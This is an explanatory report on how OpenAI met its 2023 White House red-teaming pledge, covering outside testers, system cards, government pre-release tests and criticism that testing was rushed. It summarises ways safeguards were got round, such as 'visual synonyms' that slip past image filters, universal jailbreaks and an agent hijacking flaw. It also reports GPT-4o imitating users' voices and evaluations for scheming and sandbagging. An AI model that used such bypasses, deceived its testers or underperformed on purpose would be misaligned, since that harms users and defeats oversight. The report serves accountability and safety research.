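# How OpenAI Carried Out Its July 2023 Pledge of Internal and External Red Teaming

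## What OpenAI promised in July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that it had secured eight safety commitments from seven artificial intelligence companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments ranged from watermarking AI-generated images to protecting models from theft. They were voluntary, and a company faced no penalty for breaking one. The first was on red teaming. Each company promised to have people inside and outside the company attack its most powerful new models to find dangerous weaknesses, and to disclose how it did this.

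OpenAI reprinted the commitments in full on its website. Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, said there that the commitments added "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new AI laws. How specific they were depends on a few terms.

### The basic terms

Red teaming means trying to make a model or product fail or do harm, to find its weaknesses. A red teamer might try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to culture a pathogen. A company's own staff do internal red teaming, while external red teaming is done by outsiders, usually experts whom the company has chosen and paid. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) that many AI companies already did some of this before the pledge.

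An evaluation is any systematic test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The White House counted red teaming as one kind of evaluation, but the word usually means a fixed set of scored tasks, such as several hundred questions on virology. Scores allow comparison between models. Red teamers look for individual failures, and if they find none, the model may be safe or they may simply have run out of time. A third-party assessment goes further than hired red teaming because an outside organisation applies its own methods, or reviews the company's, and reaches its own conclusion.

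OpenAI publishes the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a model and covers its risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, describes these cards as covering safety evaluations, limits on performance, societal risks and the results of adversarial testing, another name for red teaming.

Two more terms describe what a tester is given to test. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training, and it is often not the version later released to the public. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to prevent misuse. A tester can learn how well the safeguards work by testing a model that has them, but needs a version that does not refuse to learn what the model could do without them.

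### The red-teaming commitment

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* is a few pages long, with less than a page on red teaming. The opening line of that section commits the companies to internal and external red teaming in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security. It does not specify how much of the work should go to outsiders, so a company could give nearly all of it to its own staff and still have done both kinds.

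In the next sentence, the most demanding one, the companies promise to develop "a multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for all major public releases of new models within scope. A company would therefore break the promise if it tested one flagship model and skipped the next. Because the promise is limited to public releases, it excludes models that a company uses only internally, however capable they are.

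The regime must include "drawing on independent domain experts". A domain expert knows the field in which the harm would occur, such as virology, rather than AI. The White House did not define "independent". An academic whom OpenAI picks, pays and binds to secrecy is independent in that they are not an employee, but may not be independent in any other sense.

The companies also promised "significant attention" to five areas of risk:

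- Biological, chemical and radiological weapons: whether a model makes it easier to design, build, acquire or use one.
- Cyber capabilities: whether it helps someone find and exploit flaws in software. The drafters added that such skills also have defensive uses, and that a company might reasonably leave them in.
- Tool use and interaction with other systems, up to and including control of physical equipment.
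- Self-replication: whether a model can make copies of itself.
- Societal risks, with bias and discrimination as the examples.

The risks on the list vary widely. Companies had measured bias in language models for years, while self-replication was still mostly a theoretical worry in 2023. The expertise needed to test for one is of little use for the other, so a company that takes the list seriously needs several groups of testers.

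Finally, the companies agreed to publish their red-teaming and safety procedures in their transparency reports. Under the sixth commitment, the report for each significant new release within scope should include the safety evaluations carried out, the model's important limitations, and the results of the adversarial testing the company used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy. For dangerous capabilities, a company need publish only as much as is responsible. This exception is reasonable, since a full account of how a model helped with a nerve agent would itself be dangerous, but it leaves each company to decide what is responsible.

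### Which models, and for how long

Where the commitments refer to particular models, they cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

The text does not explain how to compare models "overall", so it is unclear whether it covers a small, cheap model that beats GPT-4 at mathematics but loses to it elsewhere. "Current" is ambiguous too. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4's level, and OpenAI's later flagship models easily exceed it. If the threshold rises with the industry, a new OpenAI model that trails a rival's is out of scope, however dangerous it may be. The examples refer to "currently released models", which fits the fixed threshold somewhat better but does not settle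 the matter. OpenAI does not seem to have relied on the narrow reading in deciding what to report. Its February 2025 update lists system cards for Sora, a video generator, and Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, alongside those for its main models.

Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, signed in September 2023, and the White House changed which models the commitments covered for them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the version for these later signatories, covers any model more powerful than the most advanced model the same company has produced. The White House probably made this change because a company that never reached the industry frontier would have promised nothing about its models under the July wording. For a company at the frontier, the two versions cover much the same models until a competitor overtakes it. The September version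 is also looser because the five risk areas apply only "where relevant to the model’s capabilities and use case", a qualifier absent from the July version that OpenAI signed.

The pledge has no end date, but the companies said they intended to follow it until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. That wording does not specify whose regulations count, or whether a law that overlaps with one commitment would end only that commitment or all eight.

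By December 2026 there were two serious candidates. One is the European Union's AI Act, whose *Article 55* requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. It comes close to the promise of red teaming, although the sentence on adversarial testing doesn't mention outside testers.

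The other is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework describing their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model they must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which they can do in a system card. On its face, this requires developers to report on outside testing but not to have it done, so a developer that involved no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The law also concerns catastrophes, defined as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries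 or more than a billion dollars in damage, and this definition does not include bias and discrimination, the pledge's fifth area.

Two more state laws take effect in 2027: New York's RAISE Act on 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and an Illinois law the same year. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive framework when the law firm Morrison Foerster published *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* in September 2026. That month OpenAI signed a newer White House accord, which promises an independent external auditor. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that this accord is also voluntary, so it is not regulation. Lawyers could argue either side of whether the European or the Californian law has already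 ended the July pledge.

### What the text leaves open

The pledge sets no minimum number of testers or hours, which makes it hard to check whether OpenAI kept its word. External red teaming could mean two experts working for a weekend or two hundred working for six months.

The pledge also lets OpenAI decide how much access testers get. They might receive the final model or an early checkpoint. They might test it with every safeguard in place, or use a "helpful-only" version trained to answer any request. They might or might not see the chain of thought, the reasoning text that newer models write before they answer and that users often cannot read. Each of these choices affects what testers can find.

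The red-teaming commitment itself does not require testing to take place before release. The fact sheet that the White House issued the same day, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), does describe the testing as taking place before release and "carried out in part by independent experts". The preamble to the commitments also refers to making products safe before the public gets them.

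Reporters noticed some of the gaps at once. PBS, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Courthouse News found it unclear who the independent experts were and how they would be chosen. WilmerHale noted the lack of a common set of tests or benchmarks.

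Two omissions matter most for independence. First, the company must publish, but outside testers get no right to publish anything themselves, so a tester who disagrees with the system card may have no way to say so. Second, the commitments give nobody outside the company the power to delay a release, and none of the eight requires a company to hold a model back because of what its red teamers find.

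There is a case for such loose drafting. The White House described the testing of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and in mid-2023 there was no accepted standard for it to copy. Several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called the commitments a good first step, quicker and more flexible than legislation. But because the wording is so flexible, almost any amount of red teaming satisfies it.

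### How OpenAI scored

This problem affected the most thorough attempt to measure compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed by then. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 (83%), against an average of 52%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13%. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues revised several companies' scores and put the average at 53.3%, but OpenAI's score stayed the same.

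On red teaming OpenAI scored 100%. Only Anthropic matched it. The average was 35%, and six companies scored zero, including Inflection, which had signed alongside OpenAI in July 2023. Three indicators make up the red-teaming score:

| Indicator | What a company had to show | What earned OpenAI the point |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red teaming | Internal work, distinct from external, on misuse, societal risks and national security | The system card for o1, its flagship model at the end of 2024 |
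| External red teaming | An organised exercise with outside experts, whose role the company describes; a bug bounty is not enough | The launch of the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts |
| Coverage of risks | Red teaming in every risk area that the commitment lists | The o1 system card's account of external red teaming |

None of these conditions depends on how long the testers worked, what access they had or what they found. Wang and colleagues could hardly have required more, because the commitment doesn't specify how much red teaming companies must do. They themselves ask how much internal or external red teaming the White House wanted. Two of them scored every indicator separately and agreed in 363 of 480 cases. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording.

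They also scored only what companies had chosen to disclose about themselves by 31 December 2024, leaving out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. A company that tested carefully but published nothing would score zero, though for red teaming this is less unfair than it sounds, since companies had also promised to disclose their procedures. A tester's public complaint about having too little time could not have lowered OpenAI's score. Full marks therefore show that OpenAI described a red-teaming programme that met the scoring criteria, but not that the programme was thorough.

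They are also weak evidence about "all major public releases". OpenAI's perfect score is based on one system card and one announcement, and it covers none of the models the company released from 2025 onwards.

The score also does not separate what OpenAI did because of the pledge from what it would have done anyway, which is a problem because red teaming was already common practice. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies that make public commitments could report, perhaps six months later, on what they had done about each one and whether it was a change from their earlier practice. The White House did not ask for such a report in 2023 or set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their word.

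## Hired experts as red teamers, September 2023 to November 2024

### The Red Teaming Network

Two months after signing the pledge, OpenAI began to set up a standing pool of outside testers, the Red Teaming Network. Until then, it had recruited experts separately before each major release. In its open call, OpenAI (2023) invited specialists in 26 fields, including chemistry, law, child safety and steganography (hiding messages inside other text or images). Applicants did not need experience with AI. In selecting members, OpenAI looked for people who had proven expertise, came from varied backgrounds, spoke more than one language and had no conflicts of interest.

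OpenAI said it would contact members when a project suited their expertise, and warned them not to expect to test every new model. It wrote that as little as five hours in a year would be useful. It promised to pay for time spent on projects but gave no rate. A few months earlier, the Financial Times (2023) had reported that the experts who tested GPT-4 each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and that most of those interviewed received about $100 an hour.

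Members worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI told them that projects might stay confidential indefinitely. They remained free to publish their own research. OpenAI pointed out that it had often published red-teaming findings in system cards and blog posts, but it chose which findings to release.

OpenAI called the Network's work "a complement to externally specified governance practices, such as third party audits". According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI also distinguished the Network from third-party assessments. Ahmad said the Network looks for new risks and stress-tests systems, while third-party assessments bring in specialists in a particular area, such as government AI safety institutes.

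Applications closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI wrote that it might reopen them, but it has announced no later round on its page for the Network. It kept using the Network. In its December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI described a safety comparison in which members talked to o1 and GPT-4o side by side, without knowing which was which, and rated the conversations. Two months later OpenAI called the Network "extensive" but did not say how many members it had.

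### GPT-4V and DALL-E 3

Within days of the open call, OpenAI published the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images as well as text. The card names 25 outside testers, whom OpenAI must have recruited separately, since applications to the Network had only just opened. It focuses on six areas where OpenAI found their feedback especially useful: scientific proficiency, medical advice, stereotyping and ungrounded inferences, disinformation, hateful content, and "visual vulnerabilities", which are errors that depend on how a user presents the images. For instance, when testers showed the model several state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first.

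Testers with medical training found that GPT-4V sometimes answered a question about a medical image correctly and sometimes got the same question wrong. It could also confuse left and right. Doctors read a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image is the patient's left. A model that doesn't follow this convention may place a disease on the wrong side of the body. OpenAI describes no fix for this problem, but warns in the card that it considers the model unfit for any medical function.

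An ungrounded inference is a conclusion about a person that nothing in the image or the prompt supports. When testers asked early versions of GPT-4V to choose between several options and explain the choice, the answers often contained stereotypes. When testers asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model focused on her body weight. OpenAI used examples from the red-teaming campaigns to train GPT-4V to refuse such requests, and in OpenAI's own tests the model then refused all of them. GPT-4V also usually refused to produce hateful content when a tester named a well-known hate group, but it could miss less familiar names and symbols. OpenAI added refusals for only some of these cases.

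OpenAI relied on its earlier assessment of GPT-4 for three of the pledge's five risk areas, which were weapons, self-replication and interaction with other systems. Its reason, given in a footnote, was that image input did not meaningfully change those capabilities. OpenAI (2023) summarised the earlier results in a statement for that autumn's UK AI Safety Summit. Using GPT-4 instead of a search engine had shortened some weapons-related research by several hours, although access to the model was not enough to build a weapon. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had found early versions ineffective at replicating themselves. Carrying the results over is easier to defend for self-replication than for weapons, because GPT-4V, unlike the text-only model, could read specialised diagrams from scientific papers.

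The GPT-4V card is also poor evidence that the pledge changed anything, because OpenAI finished training the model in 2022 and began giving outsiders early access in March 2023, four months before the pledge. The first outsider to get access was Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind people.

DALL-E 3, an image generator from October 2023, is a better test of the pledge because OpenAI called it its first major public release of a new model since signing and said the commitments covered its red teaming of the model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) names 16 outside testers. Seven of them also appear in the GPT-4V card, so the two exercises drew on 34 named people.

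The testers looked at weapons, disinformation, sexual content and bias. They found that users could get past the prompt filters with "visual synonyms", harmless words that produce a forbidden image, such as "red liquid" instead of blood. Asking for the style of grainy security-camera footage could also get past some refusals and make pictures of invented events more believable. The testers were less worried about diagrams related to weapons, partly because the model got the science wrong.

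Red teamers and early users found that DALL-E 3 would draw public figures even when the prompt didn't name them. OpenAI added refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a filter on finished images. The share of images showing public figures then fell from 2.5% to zero on 500 test prompts written by GPT-4, but was still about 0.7% on 500 harder prompts from early users.

OpenAI left tool use and self-replication out of the red teaming of DALL-E 3 because the model did not meaningfully change those risks. This is sensible for an image generator, but the July pledge has no exception for irrelevant risks. Even a model that OpenAI counted as within scope did not get red teaming in all five of the pledge's areas.

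### GPT-4o and the imitated voice

GPT-4o can listen and speak as well as read, and OpenAI recruited far more people to test it. A safety update from OpenAI (2024) reported more than 70 external experts by May 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published that August, reported more than 100, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. The card lists the same 26 fields of expertise as the Network's open call, in the same order, which suggests that OpenAI recruited many of the testers through the Network. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate AI models, tested GPT-4o separately.

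The red teamers worked from early March to late June 2024, in four phases:

| Phase | Red teamers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints that took and produced text and audio, in single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards, which also accepted images |
| 3 | 65 | Later checkpoints and release candidates with better safeguards, in longer conversations |
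| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in real-time conversations through the iPhone app |

The numbers add up to 170, so many people probably took part in more than one phase. OpenAI does not report how many hours they worked.

Their most striking discovery was that GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice in its replies, even when nobody had asked it to or attacked the model. A model that can copy a voice from a short sample could help people commit fraud or impersonate others, and users are likely to find it unsettling to suddenly hear their own voice.

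OpenAI responded by training the model on examples in which the assistant kept to one of a few preset voices, recorded with actors. It also built a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model generates it and stops the output if the voice does not match the chosen preset.

OpenAI tested the classifier on recordings that included other preset voices, a range of human voices, and clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Of the clips it flagged, 4% in English and 5% in other languages were false alarms. OpenAI does not give the number of recordings behind these figures. The company acknowledged that conversations in other languages might end more often than necessary. The model can still imitate a user, so the protection depends on the classifier.

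### How OpenAI runs a campaign

In November 2024 OpenAI published its fullest account of the method. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, divide a red-teaming campaign into four steps:

1. **Choosing the testers.** OpenAI's staff first set priorities, based on what they expect the model to be able to do and on earlier problems, and then look for people to match. For GPT-4 the priorities included the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for DALL-E 3 disinformation and bias mattered more.
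2. **Choosing the versions of the model** that the testers will get.
3. **Providing an interface, instructions and a format for findings.** People looking for unknown risks get open-ended instructions, and others get set topics. A typical finding consists of the prompt, the model's output, the type of harm and a rating of the risk.
4. **Sorting the findings and building tests from them.** Staff decide whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave.

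Testers can widen the list of topics, but OpenAI controls every step. The second has the most effect on what they can find, and Ahmad and colleagues compare four levels of access:

| What testers get | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | Shows basic capabilities early enough to influence later training | Harder to use, may not show everything the model can do, and OpenAI may have to prepare it specially |
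| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Allows tests of refusals and of abilities added in later training | Does not reflect the safety of the released product |
| Unreleased model with safeguards in both the model and the product | Allows tests of some product-level safeguards, such as filters | May lack the monitoring and enforcement that protect the public version |
| Released product | Includes every safeguard that users will meet | Testers find problems only after the public has access |

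No single level of access is enough, because refusals hide what a model could do, while a tester with an early, unprotected checkpoint may report problems that OpenAI fixes before release. GPT-4o's testers moved through several levels as the model developed, which at least let OpenAI see which problems persisted. Ahmad and colleagues concede that measuring capabilities thoroughly may require deeper access than any of the four levels provides.

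The fourth step is to turn the experts' findings into tests that OpenAI can rerun on each new version. A finding usually starts as one conversation, and paying experts to repeat it for every version would be slow and expensive. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like those from its red teamers. A second program based on GPT-4 then checked whether ChatGPT, which passes users' requests to the image generator, had refused each prompt or rewritten it safely. Such a test costs little to rerun, but it will mostly catch failures similar to those that someone has already found.

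OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) presents this white paper and a study of automated red teaming. In the study, one model generates forbidden requests and a second learns by trial and error to trick ChatGPT into answering them. Automated attackers tend to repeat known tricks or produce new ones that fail, so the researchers rewarded the second model both for succeeding and for using attacks unlike its earlier ones.

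### How independent the testers were

Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment as one benefit of external red teaming. They argue that outside experts make the results more trustworthy by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Critics doubt that this works when the company picks the experts.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues accept that inviting outsiders to test models before release is worthwhile. But they argue that evaluators chosen by the company they evaluate have a conflict of interest, and that companies may favour researchers who share their values. They also report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helps an outsider get into its access programmes. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, a sample they admit is skewed.

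Pay is probably the weakest objection to the Network. At something like $100 an hour for a few hours a year, few experts would have had much income to lose by annoying OpenAI. Secrecy is a more serious objection, because the agreement could keep a member from publicly disputing a system card, and readers could not tell whether a campaign had found little or OpenAI had left out its findings.

Longpre and colleagues wanted AI companies to protect researchers who tested their models without an invitation. The companies' terms of service prohibited much of this research, and Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost their accounts, including at OpenAI. They proposed a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. They also proposed a technical safe harbour to protect the researchers' accounts,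 with universities or non-profits able to vet applicants in the company's place. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. The proposal concerns models already on the market, so it would not have given outsiders a role in decisions before release.

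OpenAI later tried a format that depended less on invitations. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) describes a public contest with a $500,000 prize pool for finding new vulnerabilities in two of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Another criticism is that the term "red teaming" is too loose to assure anyone that a model is safe. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including OpenAI's on GPT-4, and surveyed 104 research papers. It found no agreement on what red teaming covers, who should do it or what a company should disclose afterwards. All six exercises turned up problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The paper suggests that internal teams may be reluctant to recommend withholding a model, and that external teams usually lack the power to enforce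 it. It concludes that offering red teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater".

Feffer and colleagues do not dismiss the practice, however. In all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The imitated voice supports this point, since a fixed set of questions scored on the text of the answers would not have caught it. The cases come from public reports, so Feffer and colleagues could not see what companies did in private. Red teaming indicates how a model might fail, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has pointed out, but the public often treats it as a guarantee that the model is safe.

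OpenAI concedes much of this. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming "is not a panacea", citing Feffer and colleagues and Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, according to AI Now Institute's *Heidy Khlaaf*. OpenAI told the US standards agency in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) that red teaming aims for breadth rather than depth and cannot measure how likely or severe a harm would be. Before the pledge, OpenAI had admitted in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that its choice of red teamers introduced biases and probably influenced how they interpreted particular risks.

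The white paper also lists practical problems. Findings go out of date as OpenAI updates a model, and the work is expensive. It can harm testers who spend hours with disturbing material and give testers with research or business interests an unfair head start. Details of a successful attack may help criminals if they leak. As models improve, fewer people will know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. The list does not mention that OpenAI chooses the testers and binds them to secrecy. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming needs thresholds set from outside and accountability for the risks it uncovers, but the Network provided neither.

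## Testing before release by evaluators and governments, 2024 to 2026

Besides hiring experts, OpenAI let outside organisations run their own tests on its models. The first were small non-profits and companies that evaluate AI models, followed by the American and British governments. These testers could choose their own questions, but OpenAI decided whether, when and in what form they got the model.

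### Three kinds of outside work

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides this work into three kinds. One is independent evaluation, in which an outside team runs its own tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, outside teams studied how long the model could work unaided, whether it would deceive people or undermine oversight, how well it could plan laboratory work, and how good it was at hacking. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints and some of its own results. The cybersecurity and biology testers had versions both with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's chain of thought. Reading it helps them detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, because the answers alone may not reveal this.

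In a methodology review, outsiders check OpenAI's own experiments. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Because anyone can retrain such a model, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It wanted to see whether this version would reach "High" in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating severe risks and deciding what each rating requires before release. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so reviewers instead spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods and results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the others. This division of labour is sensible, but reviewers can judge only the experiments that OpenAI chose to run.

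OpenAI calls the remaining kind of testing expert probing. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out computer tasks for the user, it gave specialists a helpful-only model and asked them to try their own biological scenarios. They then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming because the specialists judge how useful the answers are rather than attack the safeguards. But OpenAI uses their scores in its own assessment and the specialists publish no conclusions themselves, so in practice they resemble the hired red teamers more than independent evaluators.

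An independent evaluation can affect a release only if it comes early enough. Outsiders tested early checkpoints of GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but OpenAI brought in METR and Apollo Research to test GPT-4o only after the text version had gone public in May 2024. METR gave the model 77 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research. Apollo looked for the abilities a model would need for scheming, which means pursuing its own goals while hiding them from people. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that GPT-4o reasoned well about other people's beliefs when answering questions, but was too weak at reasoning about itself in practical tasks to be likely to scheme with catastrophic results. OpenAI did not publish the system card until 8 August, about three months after the launch.

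### How the governments came in

In June 2023, a month before the White House pledge, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies had agreed to share. That November, he announced that leading companies and governments would work together to test new models before release.

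By spring 2024, there were doubts about whether this testing was happening. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK's new AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) any model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. UK AISI wrote of "real engagement" by leading companies on testing before release, but did not name them in that statement, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was one of them.

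The American arrangement was more formal. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing and Evaluation*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. NIST presented the tests as building on the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. It announced no minimum period of access and no power to delay a release.

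### The joint test of o1

The two institutes tested o1 before OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024, gave OpenAI their findings, and published them on 18 December. The tests covered cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes three methods: asking the model questions, giving it tasks to complete with software tools, and having scientists watch it work. Specialists from other agencies, including the National Security Agency, helped the American team.

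To judge any risk o1 added, the institutes compared it with four models already public: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the cybersecurity tests, a model got credit for a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
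| Cybersecurity tasks for a technical non-expert | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Cybersecurity tasks for an apprentice | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

The full technical report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives two different scores for o1 on the apprentice tasks. One summary in the report gives 46%, equal to the best reference model's score, but the detailed results and NIST's overview both give 36%.

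The American institute found that o1 performed about as well as the best reference models on biology questions. Access to specialist software improved o1's answers, especially about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

The institutes concluded that o1 mostly performed much like existing models, except in cryptography. It solved every public cybersecurity challenge that any reference model solved, as well as three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. Its ten-point lead is uncertain because each of the two scores has a standard error of about eight points.

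The version of o1 that the two institutes tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output, and it lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. Institute staff rewrote prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher. UK AISI tried only one design for the software that let o1 act as an agent, and said it could not estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. Both institutes said their access was limited but did not say how long it lasted. They also cautioned against treating the results as evidence of whether o1 was safe or fit to release.

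The same month, OpenAI started a smaller program that invited individual researchers to apply for early access to its next models, to build new evaluations or demonstrate dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* describes the program as an addition to its formal testing and red teaming. Applications closed on 10 January 2025.

### Finding and fixing flaws in 2025

In 2025 the American and British governments began testing OpenAI's safeguards and products by attacking them, in addition to evaluating its models. The attacks exposed specific flaws for OpenAI to fix. That year the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its British counterpart replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security".

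CAISI had early access to study how ChatGPT Agent was built, then red-teamed the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in a session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. It reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, though the product was already public.

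UK AISI began earlier, in May 2025, by testing the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods of attack that get past the safeguards on many different requests. The work was still going on when OpenAI launched the agent in July and GPT-5 a month later, and the two sides met about once a week. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI tried again.

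OpenAI gave UK AISI far more access than a real attacker would have: unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI therefore found some problems that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to find, and found them faster.

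UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI fixed product settings that had let harmful content through without triggering moderation, corrected faults in how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its misuse classifiers. It also tested its monitoring against the universal jailbreaks UK AISI had discovered. Towards the end, developing an attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by then.

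This is the best evidence from 2025 that outside testing changed an OpenAI product. However, the account comes from OpenAI itself, and a stronger safeguard may still fail. The evidence also suggests that repeated rounds of attack and repair can achieve more than a single scored test shortly before launch, if OpenAI allows enough time.

### The charge of haste

Several people involved in the testing thought OpenAI allowed too little of it. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its Preparedness Framework tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. People familiar with the matter said that some safety staff felt pressed to hurry and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One of the Post's sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

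OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. A member of its preparedness team said a week had been enough, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed the tests beforehand, and if the results were alarming, the company planned to launch an earlier version it had already tested. But the same person said afterwards, "Let's not do it again," and OpenAI promised more time in future. The story concerned the Preparedness Framework tests rather than the external red teaming, which ran from March to late June and was still under way when the text version went public.

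The second major report came from the Financial Times in April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), eight people who worked for OpenAI or for outside testers said they now had days for work that used to take months. GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two more complaints from the report. OpenAI had run some of its most demanding misuse tests, which involve retraining a model, only on older and weaker models. Testers also often worked on checkpoints rather than the final version, which a former employee called bad practice.

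OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, answered that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company said that automating tests had made it more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the released models.

METR's access offers a partial check on both sides:

| Model | When METR got access | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | After the text version's release | A public model |
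| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | One week before release | An earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | About two to three weeks before release | Earlier checkpoints |
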